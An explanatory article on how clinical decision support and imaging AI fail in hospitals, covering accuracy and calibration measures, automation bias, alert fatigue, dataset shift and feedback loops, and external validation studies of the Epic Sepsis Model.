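# How clinical decision support and imaging AI fail in hospitals: automation bias, performance drift and local validation

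## Clinical decision support and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician an alert, a risk score, an image marking or a recommendation about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates computer-based versions to the 1970s, when they connected poorly with other hospital systems and were often limited to universities. Many now run inside the electronic health record, the program in which staff order drugs, read test results and write notes. The term can also cover documentation templates and reference material, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

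A laboratory analyser gives the clinician a measurement to interpret. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that decision support supplies the interpretation itself, so a mistake in it can pass straight into the clinician's reasoning.

### The kinds of tool

Rule-based alerts are the simplest form of clinical decision support. They follow IF-THEN rules written by people, such as showing a warning if a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. The FDA guidance gives a related example, a rule that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. Such software doesn't learn from data, so its accuracy depends entirely on the rule and the patient's record. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to get patients vaccinated after removal of the spleen. It relied on the problem list, so it did not fire for patients whose operation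 was recorded only elsewhere.

Developers build risk scores from the records of past patients. Each record has a label, the recorded outcome or diagnosis against which they train and judge predictions. They fit a model that turns vital signs, laboratory results and other entries into a probability. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, is a common target because its early signs are vague and delay is dangerous. A sepsis model can recalculate its score as new results arrive and raise an alert when the score passes a set value. The Epic Sepsis Model, from a large vendor of health record software, works this way.

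Imaging AI analyses the image itself. It may mark a suspicious area on a mammogram or score the whole examination. On a chest X-ray, it may outline a possible nodule or move the image up the radiologist's queue.

Language models work with text. A doctor enters a patient's symptoms and test results and gets back a list of possible diagnoses, or the software drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) separates these generative systems from predictive ones because a language model can return different text when asked the same question twice, which makes it hard to say exactly what a hospital is testing.

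### Who builds, configures and uses them

A decision support system may come from the company that sells the health record, a specialist imaging firm or the hospital's own staff. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed junior doctors in Australia. All of the doctors used commercial systems, and two also used homegrown ones.

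After a decision support tool is built, the hospital's informatics staff usually work with clinicians to configure it. They decide whether an alert interrupts the user or appears as an icon in a corner, what triggers it, and who receives it. These choices can make an alert malfunction even when its medical content is sound. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one such alert, which prompts doctors to verify a newly admitted patient's home medications, a job they share with pharmacists. The alert fires when a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished.

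The person who acts on the output is often someone else, such as a nurse who gets the sepsis alert, a pharmacist checking an order, a radiologist reading the scan, or a junior doctor. Junior doctors receive a large share of hospital alerts. Few of these people helped choose the settings.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition it is meant to detect. The tool flags 80 of the 100 patients with the condition and 90 of the 900 without it.

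| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition and the tool flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. If it leaves 810 of the other 900 patients unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which here is 80 of 170, or 47%. A tool with fairly high sensitivity and specificity can therefore still be wrong in more than half of its alerts.

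These measures don't contradict each other, because they are calculated on different groups of patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are calculated on patients grouped by outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the alert. Positive predictive value is calculated on patients who triggered an alert, and the alert is all the nurse has at that point.

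Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If a hospital uses the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on a ward where 20 patients in 1,000 have the condition, it produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls to 14%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a value measured in intensive care will hold on a general ward.

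Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide when most patients are well. In the table it is 89%, but a program that never raised an alert would reach 90%.

The tool usually computes a score and raises an alert or calls a case positive when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches some of the 20 missed patients but adds false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds because it implies a judgment about harm. Someone who intervenes at a predicted risk of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one.

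They recommend a measure called net benefit, which accounts for that trade-off. It takes the number of true positives, subtracts the false positives weighted by their relative harm, and divides by the number of patients. If staff act on every alert and a false one does a ninth as much harm as a true one does good, the net benefit in the table is (80 − 90/9)/1,000, or 0.07. Treating everybody, or nobody, would give zero. With the same software and patients, if a false alert did as much harm as a true one did good, the result would be (80 − 90)/1,000, or −0.01, and the hospital would do better to switch the tool off.

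AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, so the table gives one point on it. The area is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

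The 1,000 patients form 90,000 such pairs (100 × 900). In 64,800 of them, the tool flagged the ill patient and not the other, and in 1,800 it did the opposite. In the remaining 23,400, both patients fell on the same side of the threshold, so their ranking depends on their underlying scores. Depending on those scores, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98. Sensitivity and specificity at one threshold therefore do not determine the AUROC, and a ward cannot work out from the AUROC alone how many false alerts it will get at its chosen threshold.

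Some researchers call AUROC misleading for rare conditions because it can be high even when most alerts are false. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUROC properly measures ranking however rare the condition is. They also argue that no AUROC is high enough to make a model useful, which is probably the more important point for a hospital reading a sales sheet.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the event. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk, about 30 of them will have the event. If only 15 do, the model overstated the risk twofold, and a doctor who used the figure to advise these patients misinformed them about their risk.

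Two numbers summarise calibration across all patients. The calibration intercept is 0 when predicted risks are correct on average, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low. Statisticians compute it on the log-odds scale, where the group above would give about −0.9. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are spread too widely or too narrowly, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. For instance, the slope would be about 0.5 for a model that predicted 60% for a group in which 40% have the event and 5% for a group in which 10% do. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average.

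Both numbers can look fine even when the model is wrong somewhere in the middle of the range of predicted risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues therefore recommend in *Calibration* (2019) plotting a curve of observed frequency against predicted risk wherever there are enough patients.

A model can rank patients well and still predict the wrong risks, because ranking uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery. If every ADNEX risk were divided by 100, the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same, but a woman who is almost certain to have cancer would have a predicted risk below 1%, which is under the threshold.

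How much calibration matters depends on how the model is used. Ranking patients correctly is enough for sorting a radiologist's queue, but the predicted risk itself must be accurate if it is used to decide on an operation or trigger an alert at a stated level of risk. The remedy for inaccurate risks is often recalibration, which adjusts them to match local outcomes without rebuilding the model. Simple forms of recalibration don't change the order of patients, so they can't fix a model that ranks them badly.

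Not every measure suits every tool. A drug-interaction rule either fires or does not, so evaluators can count its correct and incorrect results but cannot measure calibration, because it gives no predicted risk. Before scoring a language model's free-text list of diagnoses, evaluators must decide what counts as a correct answer. Every accuracy figure also depends on the label used as the correct answer. Fosset and colleagues recount that the expert consensus definition of sepsis changed in 2016 from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on organ dysfunction. The same alerts on the same patients can therefore have a different sensitivity under each definition.

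### Automation bias, drift and failure to transfer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error, which the FDA guidance also distinguishes. A commission error means following wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a drug the patient needs because of a mistaken interaction warning. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug combination and assumes it is safe because no warning appears. The bias is hard to prove because it is defined by how the clinician reached the decision. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong marking might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers need to know what clinicians do without the advice. The FDA expects the bias to grow when a decision is urgent, because there is less time to consider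 other information.

Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which clinicians ignore advice, including good advice. Sutton and colleagues say it occurs when staff see too many insignificant alerts and start to dismiss alerts regardless of importance. The 47% in the table is a clue to how this begins. Researchers disagree on what the state consists of, with some describing mental overload and others desensitization through repetition. Newton and colleagues object that most studies infer it from how often and how fast clinicians override alerts, although these measures are a poor guide to a state of mind. An override may also be correct. One doctor can easily show alert fatigue and make omission errors on the same shift, but individual cases are easy to tell apart, because with alert fatigue the clinician dismissed a warning, whereas with an omission error no warning appeared.

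Drift is change over time in a deployed model's inputs or its performance. Either can occur without the other. A hospital may begin to admit older patients (input drift) while the model predicts as well as before. Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same, for example when a new treatment lowers the risk that those inputs used to indicate. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) list changes in referral patterns, health policy and treatment among the causes. Rule-based alerts can also become outdated when clinical practice changes and nobody updates the rule. The software usually gives no sign of these problems and keeps producing scores in the same format.

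Failure to transfer means that a model works on the patients who supplied its training data but less well elsewhere. Developers normally begin with internal validation, which tests the model on patients from the same population. The average predicted risk will match the event rate almost automatically in this test, so it cannot reveal a general over- or underestimate. External validation tests a finished model on data from an institution that did not supply its training data. Some statisticians, including Van Calster and colleagues, also count a test on patients from a later period. Local validation tests the model on the patients, equipment and workflow of the institution that will use it. A good external validation in another city does not replace local validation, because the hospital adopting the model may have different scanners, sicker patients or other habits of ordering tests.

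These failures can also occur together in one patient's care. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that receives an input unlike anything in its training data and still predicts a low risk of cancer with high confidence. The system's good record adds to the danger because people are least likely to catch errors in a system that is usually right, especially when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift.

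## Why a model can fail at another hospital or at a later date

A model's training data show how often patients with particular test results, vital signs or images turned out to have a condition. The model's accuracy can change if that relationship, or the mix of patients, is different where it is used. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, which may come from another hospital or from the same hospital some years later. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) point out in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that these two situations are mathematically equivalent, since both compare two sets of data. The same theory therefore covers failure at another hospital and drift over time.

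### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the inputs (such as age, blood pressure or an image) and Y the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of each combination of the two, and it can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of patients. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is the risk for a patient with inputs X, which a risk score tries to estimate. P(Y) is the prevalence of the condition. P(X|Y) describes how patients with and without the condition appear in the data.

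In covariate shift, the mix of patient characteristics, P(X), changes, but the probability of the outcome given those characteristics, P(Y|X), stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. Suppose that the true risk is 5% for younger patients and 25% for older ones, and that a model predicts these figures from age group alone. Half the patients are older at the hospital that developed it, and 90% are older at the hospital that buys it. The predicted risks are correct at both hospitals, so the model is perfectly calibrated at both. But the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.55, because most pairs of patients at the second hospital are in the same age group and the model can't rank them. The drop in AUROC alone could therefore be mistaken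 for a fault in the model. If the tool flags all older patients, its positive predictive value stays at 25%, while sensitivity rises from 83% to 98% and specificity falls from 56% to 12%.

Real models only approximate P(Y|X), and the approximation is usually worst for types of patients that were rare in the training data. Covariate shift can therefore damage calibration too if the new hospital admits many such patients.

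In prevalence shift, also called label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but those who have it look the same as before. Calibration and positive predictive value change, but sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not, because they depend only on how scores are distributed among patients with the disease and among those without it.

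In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, give the example of a new treatment that alters the course of a disease. If a treatment halved the risk in both age groups at the first hospital, the AUROC would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68, but predicted risks would be twice the true ones and the positive predictive value would halve. If the treatment helped only older patients, lowering their risk to 5%, the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

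| Shift | Hospital example | AUROC | Calibration | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Older patients, same risk at each age | Can rise or fall | Holds where the model's estimates were right | Equals the average risk of the flagged patients, so it may move |
| Prevalence | An outbreak | Unchanged | Risks all too high or all too low | Rises or falls with prevalence |
| Concept | A new treatment | May hold or collapse | Fails for the patients whose risk changed | Usually changes |

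The categories in the table overlap. In the age example, prevalence rose from 15% to 23% even though only P(X) changed. Prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), because each patient's risk rises or falls with the prevalence. A hospital that sees more cases than expected cannot tell from the count alone which kind of shift has occurred.

Several things also tend to change at once, which Butler and colleagues say is more common than not in healthcare. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) cites an AI that predicted obstructed kidneys in infants. Its performance fell in a silent trial, in which a tool runs on live data but its output is hidden from the people giving care. The infants' ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys and the data format all differed from those in development.

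Researchers disagree about how to classify a change of scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists it under covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues list different imaging equipment as a change in P(X|Y), because the same disease produces a different image. The classification affects the choice of remedy. Under covariate shift, developers can use importance weighting, which gives more weight in training to patients who resemble those at the new hospital. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model for which this doesn't work, because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. The hospital needs to convert the readings instead.

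Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so the disease causes the image. In that case, P(X|Y), the distribution of images for a given diagnosis, plausibly stays fixed when the disease merely becomes more common. Editing a brain scan would change the outline that a radiologist draws around a tumour, so the image causes the label.

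### What a change in prevalence does

The tool in the previous section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 47% at a prevalence of 10% and 14% at 2%. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The drop occurs because the patients start from a much lower risk, though the alert is as informative as before. An alert multiplies a patient's odds of having the condition by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), which is 0.80/0.10, or 8, at either prevalence. Odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 8 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49.

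The predicted risks become inaccurate for the same reason. If the model was well calibrated at 10% prevalence, the true odds on the ward with 2% prevalence are only 9/49 of the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 16%. The calibration intercept is about −1.7, while the slope stays at 1. Conversely, Guan and colleagues note that a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate may underpredict risk at one with a 20% rate.

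Recalibration can fix this by moving every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale. A corrected risk of 10% corresponds to 38% on the old scale, so if the hospital keeps its 10% alert threshold, the tool will flag fewer patients, with lower sensitivity and higher specificity. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), about software that looks for early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, lists both recalibration and the decision rule among the steps that a change in prevalence affects.

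The correction must also be based on patients similar to those the model will be used on. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes an attempt to correct models for childhood pneumonia with validation data that differed from the test data. The average calibration error on the test data fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it rose in 9 of 26 runs.

### Why sensitivity and specificity may change too

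The calculation above holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is often unrealistic. Sensitivity is an average over mild and severe cases. If the tool catches 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, its sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% when the share of severe cases falls from two thirds to one third, even with the same software and threshold.

Specificity also depends on what other conditions the patients without the target condition have. A sepsis tool may raise more false alerts on a surgical ward, where many patients have a fast pulse after an operation. If specificity there were 85%, sensitivity 70% and prevalence 2%, the positive predictive value would be about 9%, well below the 14% from the prevalence calculation.

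Butler and colleagues note that hospital patients are typically sicker and may have been referred by a GP, so a model built on them may be miscalibrated in general practice for people earlier in the course of a disease.

A tool's measured sensitivity also depends on the test used to establish the diagnosis. If a hospital adopts a more sensitive test, it will count more mild cases as ill. The tool will miss many of them, so its measured sensitivity will fall even though the patients and the software haven't changed. Butler and colleagues mention a related effect in cancer care, the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which more sensitive diagnostic tools move patients between disease stages without any change in their health.

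### Shortcuts, labels and clinicians' habits

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanied the disease in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose developers pool equal numbers of chest X-rays from a hospital where 30% of the patients have pneumonia and a clinic where 5% do, and each site prints its own marker in the corner of the image. A model that used only the marker would reach an AUROC of 0.72 on the pooled images but 0.5, no better than chance, within either site.

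Internal validation does not detect a network's reliance on a hospital's image markers, because the test images carry the same markers. Cropping them out may not help if contrast or image size also differs between hospitals. Zech and colleagues' 2018 study of pneumonia detection is the best-known warning that networks can learn to use such differences.

A model can also fail because its label was poorly chosen, even if it predicts that label well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined software that selected patients in the United States for extra support, using predicted future healthcare costs as a proxy for need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

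At a given score, care for both groups went on to cost about the same, so checking the predictions against recorded costs would not have revealed the problem. External validation would not reveal it either if the next hospital's cost records had the same flaw. Detecting it requires comparing the scores with a more direct measure of illness.

Labels can also be limited to the patients clinicians chose to test. Joshi and colleagues discuss AI that looks for structural heart disease on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, so labels exist only for patients whose clinicians ordered one. If a hospital ran the tool on everyone with an ECG to find missed cases, the positive predictive value measured in the labelled patients might not apply, because the disease's prevalence differs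 between the two groups. Castro and colleagues make a similar point about skin cancer, where patients have a biopsy only if the mole looks suspicious.

Clinicians' suspicions affect a model's inputs too. Suppose that doctors order a lactate test, which helps in assessing sepsis, for 100 of 1,000 patients. Thirty of them have sepsis, compared with 10 of the 900 untested patients. A model that used only whether doctors had ordered the test would have an AUROC of 0.84, although its predictions would mostly reflect what doctors already suspected. If another hospital with identical patients tests everyone on arrival, the risk among tested patients is 4% instead of 30%, and the model's AUROC is 0.5.

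Fernández-Narro and colleagues give changing laboratory protocols as an example of covariate shift. That classification would be wrong for the lactate example, because the same input now corresponds to a different risk.

Diagnosis codes and other administrative entries can change meaning in the same way. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt two commercial sepsis models from their published input lists and identified the 2015 change of coding system as a major cause of one model's decline in performance. Butler and colleagues add that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so records list earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

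### When a tool changes its own data

A tool can appear to perform worse because it works. Suppose 120 patients on a ward would develop a complication without early treatment. A tool raises 200 alerts and catches 100 of these patients. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 cases.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, became ill | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 100 | 140 |
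| Not flagged, became ill | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded positive predictive value | 50% | 30% |
| Recorded sensitivity | 83% | 75% |

The 40 prevented cases now appear in the records as false alerts. Although the tool has not got worse, its sensitivity falls because the 20 missed patients make up a larger share of those who became ill.

When clinicians act on a model's prediction, the more effectively their treatment prevents the predicted outcome, the less accurate the model may appear. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. They suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model's recommendations, which would help a hospital distinguish a successful tool from a failing one.

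Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. If the 200 flagged patients had similar inputs, a retrained model would estimate their risk at about 30% instead of 50%. With a threshold of 40%, it would stop flagging them. If staff then stopped treating them early, the 40 cases would return.

Vaid and colleagues simulated effects of this kind in 2023. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

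- A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A mortality model that developers created after a kidney injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15%.
- When the hospital introduced both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The last two results are probably more awkward for hospitals, because they mean one tool can distort the data another uses. Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients the predictions have influenced. The simulation has to assume how often clinicians act on a prediction and how well the treatment works, so its ranges show what could happen, not what does happen in a typical hospital.

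Feedback can also make a harmful tool look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

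In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the model's predictions of poor survival for patients with fast-growing tumours are correct more often.

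Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a very simple setting and show in simulations that it doesn't require extreme treatment effects. Interpreting a change in AUROC therefore requires knowing which patients the hospital treated before deployment and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Calibration is no more reliable. It would worsen in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive, but it also worsens when a sepsis tool succeeds. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes, because treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients to whom it made no difference.

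The proofs assume a single yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real treatment decisions are more complicated, so the results are more useful as a warning against relying on accuracy alone than as a way to diagnose a particular tool.

Retraining can entrench this kind of harm. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0% survival. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital will have no data on how such patients would do with it.

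*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This leaves the model less data to learn from, and it requires the hospital to know which outcomes were influenced.

### What theory cannot settle

Theory can predict the direction of an error under stated assumptions, but finding out how large these effects are in practice, and how often they occur, takes measurements on real patients. The size of an effect may also depend on what the hospital uses the model for. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model's AUROC did not fall substantially over six years of later data, while its average error in the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

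A hospital also cannot, in general, detect a change in P(Y|X) by watching the inputs. In the age example, the first hospital has the same patients before and after a treatment halves their risk. The inputs, and therefore the model's scores and alerts, stay the same, so no analysis of them can reveal that the predictions are now twice the true risk. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which presents a method for estimating accuracy without outcomes, likewise states that such estimates need assumptions about how the old data relate to the new, and that no guarantee holds under arbitrary shift.

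A model's inputs can be informative if the hospital makes an assumption, but the conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption. Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity used to flag 17% of patients and now flags 11.4%. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, prevalence must have fallen from 10% to 2%, and the positive predictive value is now 14%. But if prevalence and sensitivity have not changed, specificity must have risen to about 96%, and the positive predictive value is 70%. To find out which is true, the hospital has to check how many flagged patients had the condition.

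## Testing a risk score at other hospitals: the Epic Sepsis Model

Several US research groups have tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score in Epic Systems' health record software, at hospitals that did not supply its original training data. Their results range from worse than chance to good. Much of the difference comes from how each group defined sepsis and which scores it counted.

### What the model computes

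Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. This version is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, so the model is less likely to fit chance patterns. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory values and antibiotic orders, and the software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Hospitals choose their own alert threshold, as MedCity News (2021) reported, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

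Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Epic told customers to expect an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cites a statement by Epic's chief executive that the company's record system serves 54% of US patients. The sepsis model covers at most that share, since a hospital can use the record system without it.

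### The Michigan study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%, by a definition based on criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The score's AUROC was 0.63.

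At a threshold of 6, which Michigan's operations committee had chosen, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. On average, the model flagged about 22 new patients a day, of whom two or three had sepsis, and missed another five who had it. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, which doesn't fit these counts.) If they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

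Staff would have learned nothing new from many of the 843 correct alerts. In 660 of these cases, the patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The other 183 patients did not, so they are the ones an alert might have helped. They make up 7% of all sepsis cases and roughly a fifth of those in which antibiotics were late. The model would have flagged 38 patients for each of them.

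### The dispute with Epic

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021). Epic said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before deployment. It said that doctors and nurses on the ward would use a higher threshold and get fewer false alerts. Epic also said that the model would likely have caught the 183 patients, whom others might have missed.

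The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the one about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold was within Epic's suggested range and missed 67% of the cases, and a higher one would have missed even more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds.

The definition of sepsis is a better explanation for the gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, gave this explanation in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan Medicine article. He said that Epic had used a different definition and a different time of onset, and that its analysis wasn't wrong. Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model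 trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and Singh objected that clinicians miss some cases.

Epic later adopted Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition based on organ dysfunction, for a new version of the model. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that this definition didn't exist when it developed the first version.

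Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the label matters. They ran the new version as a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, and compared the same scores for 198,494 encounters with three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
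|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reports | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

For the same patients and software, the broadest definition of sepsis gives more than twice as many cases as the strictest, and the AUROC differs by 0.09 between them. The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times, which changes which scores count as early warnings. A difference between two sepsis tools' published AUROCs may therefore be due to different definitions of sepsis.

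### Predicting sepsis before doctors suspect it

A sepsis alert is most useful before anyone has started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model could predict sepsis that early, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020. They took each patient's highest score before each of three cut-off times. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

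| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it's of no use for judging early warning. The result in the last row is no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so the model was mostly using records that already reflected their suspicion of sepsis. The first version of the Epic model seems to have worked partly like the hypothetical model in the previous section, which predicts sepsis from the ordering of a lactate test.

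It is less certain how much of the drop comes from imitating doctors, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less data. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model lost 0.15 and the comparison model 0.09, which suggests that more than half of the Epic model's loss would have occurred even without imitating doctors. Using the highest score may also penalise any model, since a patient who stays for days has more chances to reach a high score than one whose scores stop counting after a few hours. Even so, the Epic model gave Michigan's doctors little warning that they didn't already have.

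### Why results differ between hospitals

*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), summarises a study of why the first version of the model performed better at some hospitals than others. The study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful where patients are less ill.

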